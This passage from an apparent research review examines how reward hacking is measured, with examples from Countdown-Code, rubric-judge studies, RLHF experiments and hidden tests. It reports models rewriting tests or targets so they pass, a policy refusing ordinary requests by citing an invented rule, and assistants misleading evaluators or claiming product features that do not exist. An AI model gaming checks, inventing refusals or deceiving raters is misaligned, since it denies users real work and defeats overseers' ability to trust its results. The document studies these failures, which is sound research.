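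Without a penalty, every policy scored far below the reference policy on the true reward, which is hacking by the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. With the χ² penalty on occupancy, every policy scored above it. That penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the epidemic simulator. None of the three results counts as hacking, because the definition depends only on whether the policy beats the reference. Both penalties on actions left the glucose policy slightly worse than the reference, which is technically hacking, although the shortfall is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

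In the tomato puzzle, training with the χ² penalty on occupancy produced a better policy than training on the true reward (9.17 against 8.54). A policy trained on the true reward has no proxy to exploit, so a reduction in hacking can't explain the difference. The score also depends on how well the training algorithm searched for a good policy.

The median across runs can look good even if one run hacked the reward. In the traffic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave a respectable median true reward of −1.34, but the standard deviation was 22.6. If one run in five fell to the level of the unpenalized policy, it would produce about that much spread.

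The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer outside a simulator could not do. They derive a recommended strength from theory, but calculating it requires *r*, which depends on the true reward. However, they report that the occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who had to guess would have a better chance of choosing a strength that works.

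### Countdown-Code

A true return doesn't show how a policy earned its score. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code so that a program could also label each attempt as a hack or not. The task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 10 make 35 as (10 − 3) × 5. The model receives two files. One, `solution.py`, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. The other, `test.py`, contains a function that checks the answer. The model must return both files, so it can edit either of them. The two rewards are

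$$R_{\text{proxy}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the returned test.py gives True without error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{true}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the expression equals the original target and uses each original number once}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training uses the proxy and a basic reward for formatting, and the researchers use the true reward only for evaluation. An attempt is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. A model can hack by rewriting the test to return True whatever the answer, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. This definition does not count an attempt in which the model rigs the test but also writes a correct expression.

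Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then added a common preliminary step, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally rigged the test when it couldn't find an answer. These solutions passed the filter, which checked only the proxy, and made up 1.2% of the final data, or fewer than 200 examples.

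The models still almost never hacked after imitating this data, but several began hacking more often within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both hacked in more than 96% of attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate was 96.3% when it always chose its most likely next word and 85.0% when it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%.

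Llama-3.2-3B's apparent resistance to hacking depended partly on the proportion of hacks in the imitation data. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% in all three cases, and a higher proportion only made it reach that rate sooner. At 5% it had seen 100 hacks, fewer than in the original data, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. For Qwen2.5-3B, the proportion also affected the final hack rate, which levelled off at about 19% with the lowest proportion and at roughly half of attempts with the two higher ones.

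Most of this hacking occurred on problems the model could have solved. When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78% of problems. If the model trained on data with hacks had hacked only the problems that the clean model failed, its hack rate would have been at most about 22%. It was 96.3%, which leaves at most 3.7% of problems solved. Without the clean run for comparison, that low solve rate could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

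The researchers tested several mitigations on this model.

| Mitigation | Hack rate | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a mild ban on editing the test | Below 20% | Settles near 40% |
| Prompt with a strict ban | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Drops early, then partly recovers |
| Smaller reward for hacks | Below 20%, but more slowly | Recovers and keeps rising |
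| Hacks removed from the imitation data | Near zero | About 78% |

Under the strict ban, the model never solves the task and hacks in under 20% of attempts, so its propensity is also under 20%. Readers can't tell from the hacking rate or the propensity that the model has stopped doing the task.

Inoculation prompting here meant telling the model during training that it could override the test. The model's hack rate was near 100% with that message and almost zero without it. The method therefore kept hacking in training from carrying over to later behaviour, but the model spent much of its training on hacks.

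Hacks earned a reduced reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. An honest failure still earned 0, so the model earned more by hacking whenever its chance of solving a problem honestly was lower than the reward for a hack. With a reward of 0.5, that means any problem it had less than a 50% chance of solving. This may rarely happen with a model that can learn to solve 78% of the problems, but it would happen more often on a harder set.

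For the first of these two successful mitigations, cleaning the imitation data, a developer must know the true reward for every example, though only once and before training. For the second, reducing the reward for hacks, a developer must detect them during training. Khalifa and colleagues point out that comparing the files before and after would be enough to detect hacks in their task, because every hack requires an unauthorized edit.

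### Repairing a reward and discounting it

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same three simulators and a harder tomato puzzle, but corrects the proxy and leaves the policy free to optimize it. The method trains a policy on the current proxy, then compares samples of its behaviour with those of a reference policy. A judge picks the better of each pair, a network learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. Two extra terms in the training objective limit the correction. They are meant to keep it near zero where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, and to lower only the score of the worse behaviour where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly.

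These experiments use a simulated judge that relies on the true reward and sometimes errs. It makes 361 comparisons per round in the tomato and traffic tasks and 6,241 in the epidemic simulator, which would be a lot of work for human experts.

The paper's metric fits its definition of reward hacking well. The paper adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and a narrow version of Skalse and colleagues' definition, which covers only two policies, the optimized one and the reference. It reports the average true return on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. A score below 0 is therefore hacking by Laidlaw's definition, provided the proxy was reasonable to begin with. The repaired rewards led to scores above 0 in all four environments. The proof that a repaired reward is safe in this sense covers a more favourable case than the experiments.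 It assumes a judge that never errs and that compares behaviour by how far each choice fell short of the best available.

The scores don't show why a policy did badly. In the tomato puzzle, a method that learned its reward from scratch came to reward standing on a tomato square, so its policy stayed on one square. Under a rival repair method, the policy kept going towards the sprinkler. Both policies were exploiting faulty rewards. When the researchers removed the two extra terms from their own method, its policy copied the reference policy's route. That policy seems to have failed because it never explored the rest of the grid, but all three appear in the results only as low returns.

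A score above 0 also means little when the reference policy is very weak. The researchers repeated some experiments with a randomly initialized reference policy, and the method worked about as well. That is useful for developers who have no sensible policy to start from, but almost any competent policy beats a random one and so avoids being counted as hacking. Results also depended on training length in the glucose simulator, where a new policy did well on the repaired reward at first but deteriorated when training continued well beyond the length used during the repair.

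Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes a different approach and treats uncertainty as a warning that a reward may be wrong. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value, and several simulated annotators also rate it. The agent then ranks actions by

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\left(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\right)}$$

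where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the disagreement among the estimates and σ_h is the disagreement among the annotators. In the experiments λ is 2 and the other two weights are 0.5. If both disagreements equal 1, an action with an estimated value of 4 gets a score of only 1.33.

Singha's main metric doesn't match the paper's definition of reward hacking. The paper defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action whose proxy reward greatly exceeds their true reward. That is a property of the reward function, so no change in the agent's behaviour could reduce it. The metric is how often the agent visits "trap" squares, which give a deceptive reward of 4. On a 10-by-10 grid, visits over the last 100 episodes fell from 4,289.5 with a standard method to 274.0 with the new one, a reduction of 93.6%.

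An agent can avoid traps without doing the task. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1, so an agent that walked straight to the goal would score about 8. Even an agent that took all 80 permitted steps to reach the goal would score about 2. The new agent averaged 1.23, so it can't have reached the goal every time.

The results on a 6-by-6 grid are harder to interpret. The agent's average true return there was −4.0, exactly the return for using up all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its average observed return was 9.1, about the return for walking straight there. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1. A gap of 13.1 would be an 83% reduction compared with the standard method, not the reported 95.9%. A count of the episodes in which the agent reached the goal would show whether it had learned the task or only how to avoid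 the traps.

The simulated annotators also make the traps easy to find. One of them gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement among the annotators marks the traps in advance. The experiment shows that the agent can use this disagreement, but real annotators might all be fooled by the same trap and agree about it.

Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots, where no exact true reward was available. Singha treated returns well above those of a separate, smoother-moving robot as the sign of exploitation, although a robot that walked better could also exceed that threshold.

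### Finding the answer in the output

Even when researchers know the right answer to every problem, a program still has to find the model's answer in its output. A small exploratory experiment shows how much can depend on this step. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school arithmetic problems, using a single random seed. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer between special tags.

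One run rewarded only the use of the tags. The share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, a perfect score on the reward, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Another run rewarded any response that contained the correct number anywhere. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but use of the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A weighted combination of the two rewards improved both measures.

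These accuracy figures are computed by taking the last number in a response as its answer. To check this rule, the experimenter had a language model identify the final answer in 500 responses and compared the results with those of three automatic rules. Based on the answers the language model identified, 140 of the 500 responses were correct.

| Rule for finding the answer | Responses counted as correct | Measured accuracy |
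|---|---|---|
| Correct number appears anywhere | 192 | 38.4% |
| Last number in the response | 133 | 26.6% |
| Number between the tags | 46 | 9.2% |
| Language model's reading | 140 | 28.0% |

The rule that counts only answers between the tags misses most of the correct answers because the model often left the tags out. If training taught this model only to use the tags every time, measured accuracy under that rule would rise from about 9% to 28% with no improvement in arithmetic. A paper could then report this formatting change as a large gain in true reward.

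Measured accuracy also depends on how the model generates text. After training with the last-number rule as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 on sampled responses but fell from 0.460 to 0.320 when the model always chose its most likely next word. The second comparison covers only 50 problems and uses the language model's reading, so it is weak evidence of a real decline. It is still a reason to report both settings, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they found hack rates of 96.3% and 85.0% for the same model.

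Countdown-Code mostly avoids the problem of finding the answer, because the answer is always in the same variable. A smaller problem is that its published formula for the true reward requires exact equality with the target, while the test accepts any error below 0.00001. Python computes 1/49\*49 as 0.9999999999999999, so a literal implementation of the formula would count that correct expression as a hack.

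### Loopholes known in advance

Researchers can compute an exact true reward only for tasks they understand completely, and they usually know the loopholes in those tasks too. In Countdown-Code, the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in all its hacks. Both methods are blatant and take a single step. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't cover exploits that a model disguises or spreads over a long piece of work.

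The researchers also tested whether reward hacking carries over to ordinary programming problems, using a standard set called HumanEval. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A solution could fail a hidden test because of an ordinary mistake, so the two rewards were no longer enough to identify hacking. They therefore used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to identify solutions that had copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

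After full training on Countdown-Code, the share of HumanEval solutions labelled as hacks, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training on a toy problem with one kind of exploit had therefore made the models more likely to use another kind elsewhere. Increasing the penalty for hacks during the Countdown-Code training reduced the HumanEval rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38% to 15%. Most of the remaining hacks were in the model's own solution, so comparing the test file before and after would not detect them.

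## Stronger judges and human raters in place of the true reward

No program can compute the true reward for medical advice, an essay or an explanation of a research field, so researchers need a stand-in that the policy doesn't train against. Most use a stronger reward model or language model, called a gold judge, to score the same outputs as the proxy, and some use human raters. Both methods measure reward hacking only to the extent that the judge or rater detects the flaws that the proxy rewards.

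### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed the gold-judge design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human preference labels were too expensive to collect throughout training. The design has five steps.

1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labelled comparisons.
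3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection.
5. They scored the policy's outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

At first both scores rose. With further optimization the proxy score continued to rise, but the gold score peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the gold score set to 0 for the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

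$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain is gone by *d* = 5. Larger proxies had smaller β, so optimizing against them eroded the gain more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

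These curves help distinguish a mitigation from weaker training. Stopping early leaves the policy at a different point on the same curve, whereas a proxy that is harder to exploit should raise the curve, so the policy earns more gold reward at the same distance. In these experiments, a KL penalty left the curve unchanged, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Researchers can't use distance to compare different kinds of optimization, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N does for the same gain.

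A proxy-gold gap is weaker evidence of hacking than a falling gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting outputs for high proxy scores then partly selects for positive noise. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will, on average, score only 1 point above average on gold. Stronger selection widens the gap but still improves the outputs, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length is no longer a sign of quality.

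Later studies kept the design but changed the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits the resulting win rates well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a new scaling law that accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

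One early remedy was to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) tested such ensembles against a gold score or a separate judge, since an ensemble's own score can't reveal its mistakes. Eisenstein et al. concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because some hacks exploit errors that all the models share. Averaging the scores of five models cuts the variance of the error to a fifth if their errors are random and independent, but it doesn't correct a shared error such as overrating confident prose.

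### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a gold judge to study training with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a policy can satisfy them on many prompts by learning a single template. Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so no criterion earns a reward every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

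The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from another developer and costs 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both graded the policy's answers to held-out medical and science prompts, using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on the medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

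The table shows the results for policies of this size, in percent. Every figure except the peak is an average over steps 400 to 600. A criterion is overclaimed if the training judge accepts it and the gold judge rejects it.

| Run | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Proxy-gold gap | Overclaimed criteria | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
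| Medical, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

To check that dropout doesn't shrink the gap merely by slowing training, Yang and colleagues also tracked the training reward on the full rubric and found that dropout barely changed it. This is a weak check, because the reward is near its ceiling and a somewhat slower run would end up at almost the same value. The results on the medical prompts at step 600 are better evidence. The training judge accepted about the same share of criteria with and without dropout (87% to 89%), but the gold judge accepted 52.3% with 50% dropout and 48.7% without it. The researchers also extended the runs with no dropout and 50% dropout to two passes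 through the training data. The difference persisted, so dropout hadn't merely postponed the decline by a few hundred steps.

Early stopping is a more serious alternative to dropout. On the medical prompts, the peak score without dropout (31.2%) is higher than the late score of either dropout run, and on the science prompts it is about ten points higher. A developer who runs the gold judge every 20 steps could keep the best checkpoint, and dropout would add at most 0.3 points on medicine and 2.3 on science. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't afford a gold judge and so doesn't know when to stop training.

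A policy that meets more criteria also leaves fewer for the training judge to credit wrongly. At step 600 without dropout, the gold judge rejected 51.3% of the medical criteria, and the training judge had accepted 81% of those. With 50% dropout, the gold judge rejected 47.7%, and the training judge had accepted 79% of those. The share of rejected criteria that the training judge had accepted is the counterpart of hacking propensity, and it hardly changed. On science it fell further, from 80% to 74%. Most of the drop in overclaiming therefore came from better answers, not from a lower chance that an unmet criterion would earn credit. Dropout may still have caused the better answers, since improving content matters more to the reward when templates earn less.

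The measures can also give conflicting results. When the researchers dropped 60% of the medical criteria, overclaiming fell from 40.4% to 37.8%, but the gap grew from 40.3 to 42.6 points and the gold score fell from 28.2% to 27.7%. Judged by overclaiming alone, this change would have looked like a success. On science, the gap and the overclaimed share are almost equal in every run, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

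Nearly all the results come from single training runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one dropout condition, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts with 50% dropout. The two runs had late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. If runs commonly differ by three points, chance could explain the medical gains in the table, but it is less likely to explain the gains of six to seven points on science.

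### When the gold judge makes the same mistakes

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve but couldn't make the curve fall while the proxy score rises. They concede that errors that change with the policy could. The outputs support their interpretation. Late in training without dropout, answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

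An error that the gold judge shares with the proxy is more serious, because it can hide hacking. Suppose training lowers true quality by 1 point and adds a flaw that the proxy rewards with 3 points. The proxy score rises by 2. If the gold judge rewards the flaw with 1.5 points, the gold score rises by 0.5, and the hack looks like an improvement. So a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is good evidence of hacking, but a rising gold score is much weaker evidence that no hacking occurred.

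Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

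$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Taking the gold judge from another model family helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found that the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families are equivalent to 1.5.

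These figures come from fixed sets of items. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that its judge overrates, and the gold judge may overrate some of them too. The clearest case is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained much smaller models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on examples of the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before giving a score.

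When policies were trained against judges that didn't reason, the proxy score rose but the gold score eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising. Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from one of the policies trained with reasoning judges, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The policy refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule, then added text that praised the refusal. The gold judge still missed this trick after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, like the gold judge, so this result doesn't show whether a judge from a different developer would have caught the trick.

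The small judges' agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain the difference. A judge that didn't reason, but used rubrics the gold judge had written, scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect. The best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the gold judge still detected hacking by policies trained against the rubric judge, and by policies trained against reasoning judges that had learned without examples of the gold judge's reasoning. Copying the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots. If so, a gold judge can reveal less about a proxy that resembles it more closely.

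### A better judge with the same rubric

Two judges can also share an error because both are given the same incomplete instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from incorrect verdicts by the judge. They trained policies on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three leading models from different developers then graded the policies' outputs against the same rubrics.

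To measure wrong verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker training judge on medical prompts, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The measure leaves out habits the starting model already had, but the rate can rise even when the number of wrong credits doesn't. For example, 26 wrong credits out of 66 new ones give a rate of 39%, while 26 out of 40 give 65%. The study avoids this ambiguity by also reporting scores, which show that the panel's score stopped improving while the training judge's score kept rising.

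To test the rubric itself, the researchers asked the panel to compare answers from the starting model with answers from the policy trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The judges and the answers were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, which probably encouraged the policy to add material whether or not it was correct.

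The judgements made without a rubric are also only a proxy for the true reward, and the panel may dislike length more than patients would. But training also increased the number of incorrect claims in the answers, which is hard to defend by any standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. Yang and colleagues take their medical gold score from the hard portion of HealthBench, so a higher score could partly reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

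Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They note that a better judge fixes wrong verdicts but not a poor rubric, and warn that a judge's accuracy can change as the policy improves. In one study they cite, an automatic checker caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. They recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

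Researchers can also test whether a gold judge shares a training judge's errors by planting a known bias in the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants such biases, so the researchers know which flaw the policy might learn. A gold judge fails the test if it approves outputs with that flaw. Passing is less informative, since the gold judge might still share errors that nobody planted.

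### People who approve wrong answers

Human raters, like a second model, can also miss errors that a policy learns to produce, although they would probably reject a page of placeholder headings or an invented excuse for not writing an essay. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy against a reward model built from human preferences.

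In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions, produced by the model before and after reinforcement learning. They did not know which version had produced each output. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct judgements.

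| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

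The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators didn't try less hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The result didn't depend on a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model was trained. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. Wrong answers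 therefore became more persuasive because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

The arguments in the reading task became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

Despite the paper's title, the programming experiment trained the policy to pass the two simplest tests, not to earn high human ratings. The researchers chose these tests because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar ones. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63). The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to pass human evaluation without human feedback, provided its automatic reward has the same weaknesses as the evaluators.

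Later work finds a similar divergence when the raters are simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the preferences of a language model that played the customer. They could calculate the true reward exactly. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated customer gave ratings immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the true reward fell below zero because the assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, satisfaction and the true reward rose together. The assistant trained on these later ratings also did better in a separate study with human participants.

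*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same mismatch between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common.

### What a higher human rating means

Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that people approve, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The overall approval rate is

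$$a=c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the outputs are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60%. If training raises *f*, the approval rate for wrong outputs, to 65% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. Correcting for human error with rates measured before training makes the apparent improvement larger. An evaluator who still assumes that people approve 40% of wrong outputs would calculate that 81% of outputs are correct. To correct for human error after training, the evaluator needs to measure the rates again on a new sample of the trained model's outputs, using independently established answers.

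Quick approval by users or hired raters is the easiest human measurement to hack, because it rewards whatever looks right in a few minutes. Skill alone doesn't prevent this, since the students in the programming task knew Python and could run the code but were still misled.

Expert checking with enough time and suitable tools comes closer to the true reward. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and in the programming task from an average of 34 tests per problem. Measured against these labels, accuracy had barely changed, even though the timed evaluators' approval suggested an improvement. However, ratings made without a time limit can still be unsafe to train on. The reward model in the second row of the table learned from such ratings, and the policy trained against it still misled the evaluators.

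For a preference win rate, raters say only which of two outputs is better, so the more persuasive one wins even if both are wrong. Win rates also tend to favour longer answers, so some evaluators use length-controlled versions. Win rates suit tasks where the goal is to please the reader, such as writing a birthday poem, but they can't show that medical advice has become more accurate. None of these ratings shows how the model did the task, so people have to read transcripts to find out.

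A higher human rating is good evidence of less hacking when the proxy rewarded a flaw that people can easily see. For example, if a policy had learned to fill its answers with placeholder lists to please an AI judge, and a mitigation made people prefer its answers, the mitigation probably worked. The rating is much weaker evidence when the reward model was trained on ratings from similar people under similar conditions. The policy was then already optimizing for something close to human approval, which can rise because the answers are better or because their errors are harder to find. To tell which, the evaluator has to measure how often people approve wrong answers from the new policy.

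## Hidden tests

For programming tasks, researchers can use hidden tests, which cost less than a stronger judge or a human rater. They split a task's tests into a visible part, which the model can run while it works, and a hidden part, which they run only on the finished program. A program that solves the task should pass both parts, but one fitted to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. Several studies therefore treat a visible pass combined with a hidden failure as a sign of reward hacking.

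In the leap-year task, the visible tests were 2024, 2023 and 1900. Suppose the developer holds back 2000, 2028 and 2100.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Years answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only for 2024 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 304 of 400 |
| Yes if the year divides by 4 but not by 100 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 399 of 400 |
| Full calendar rule | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 400 of 400 |

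The rigged program in the first row and the program in the second row both fail the hidden tests. The second program fails because of an ordinary mistake: it leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400. This is why Khalifa and colleagues did not count hidden-test failures as hacks without a further check.

The design is older than language models. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used it on two tools that repair programs by random search. The tools worked on 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The course instructor wrote one, and software generated the other to cover every branch of a correct solution. The tools kept a patch only if it passed all the instructor's tests they were given. The median patch they kept passed 75% of the generated tests.

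The students' final programs also failed some of the generated tests, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the tools' patches. The students had never seen the instructor's tests, only how many their programs passed. When the researchers swapped the two sets, so that the tools worked from the generated tests, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests, which were now hidden. How poorly patches do on hidden tests therefore depends partly on which tests the evaluator hides.

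### Single features and combined features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to 30 large programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. An average of 93 more tests stay hidden.

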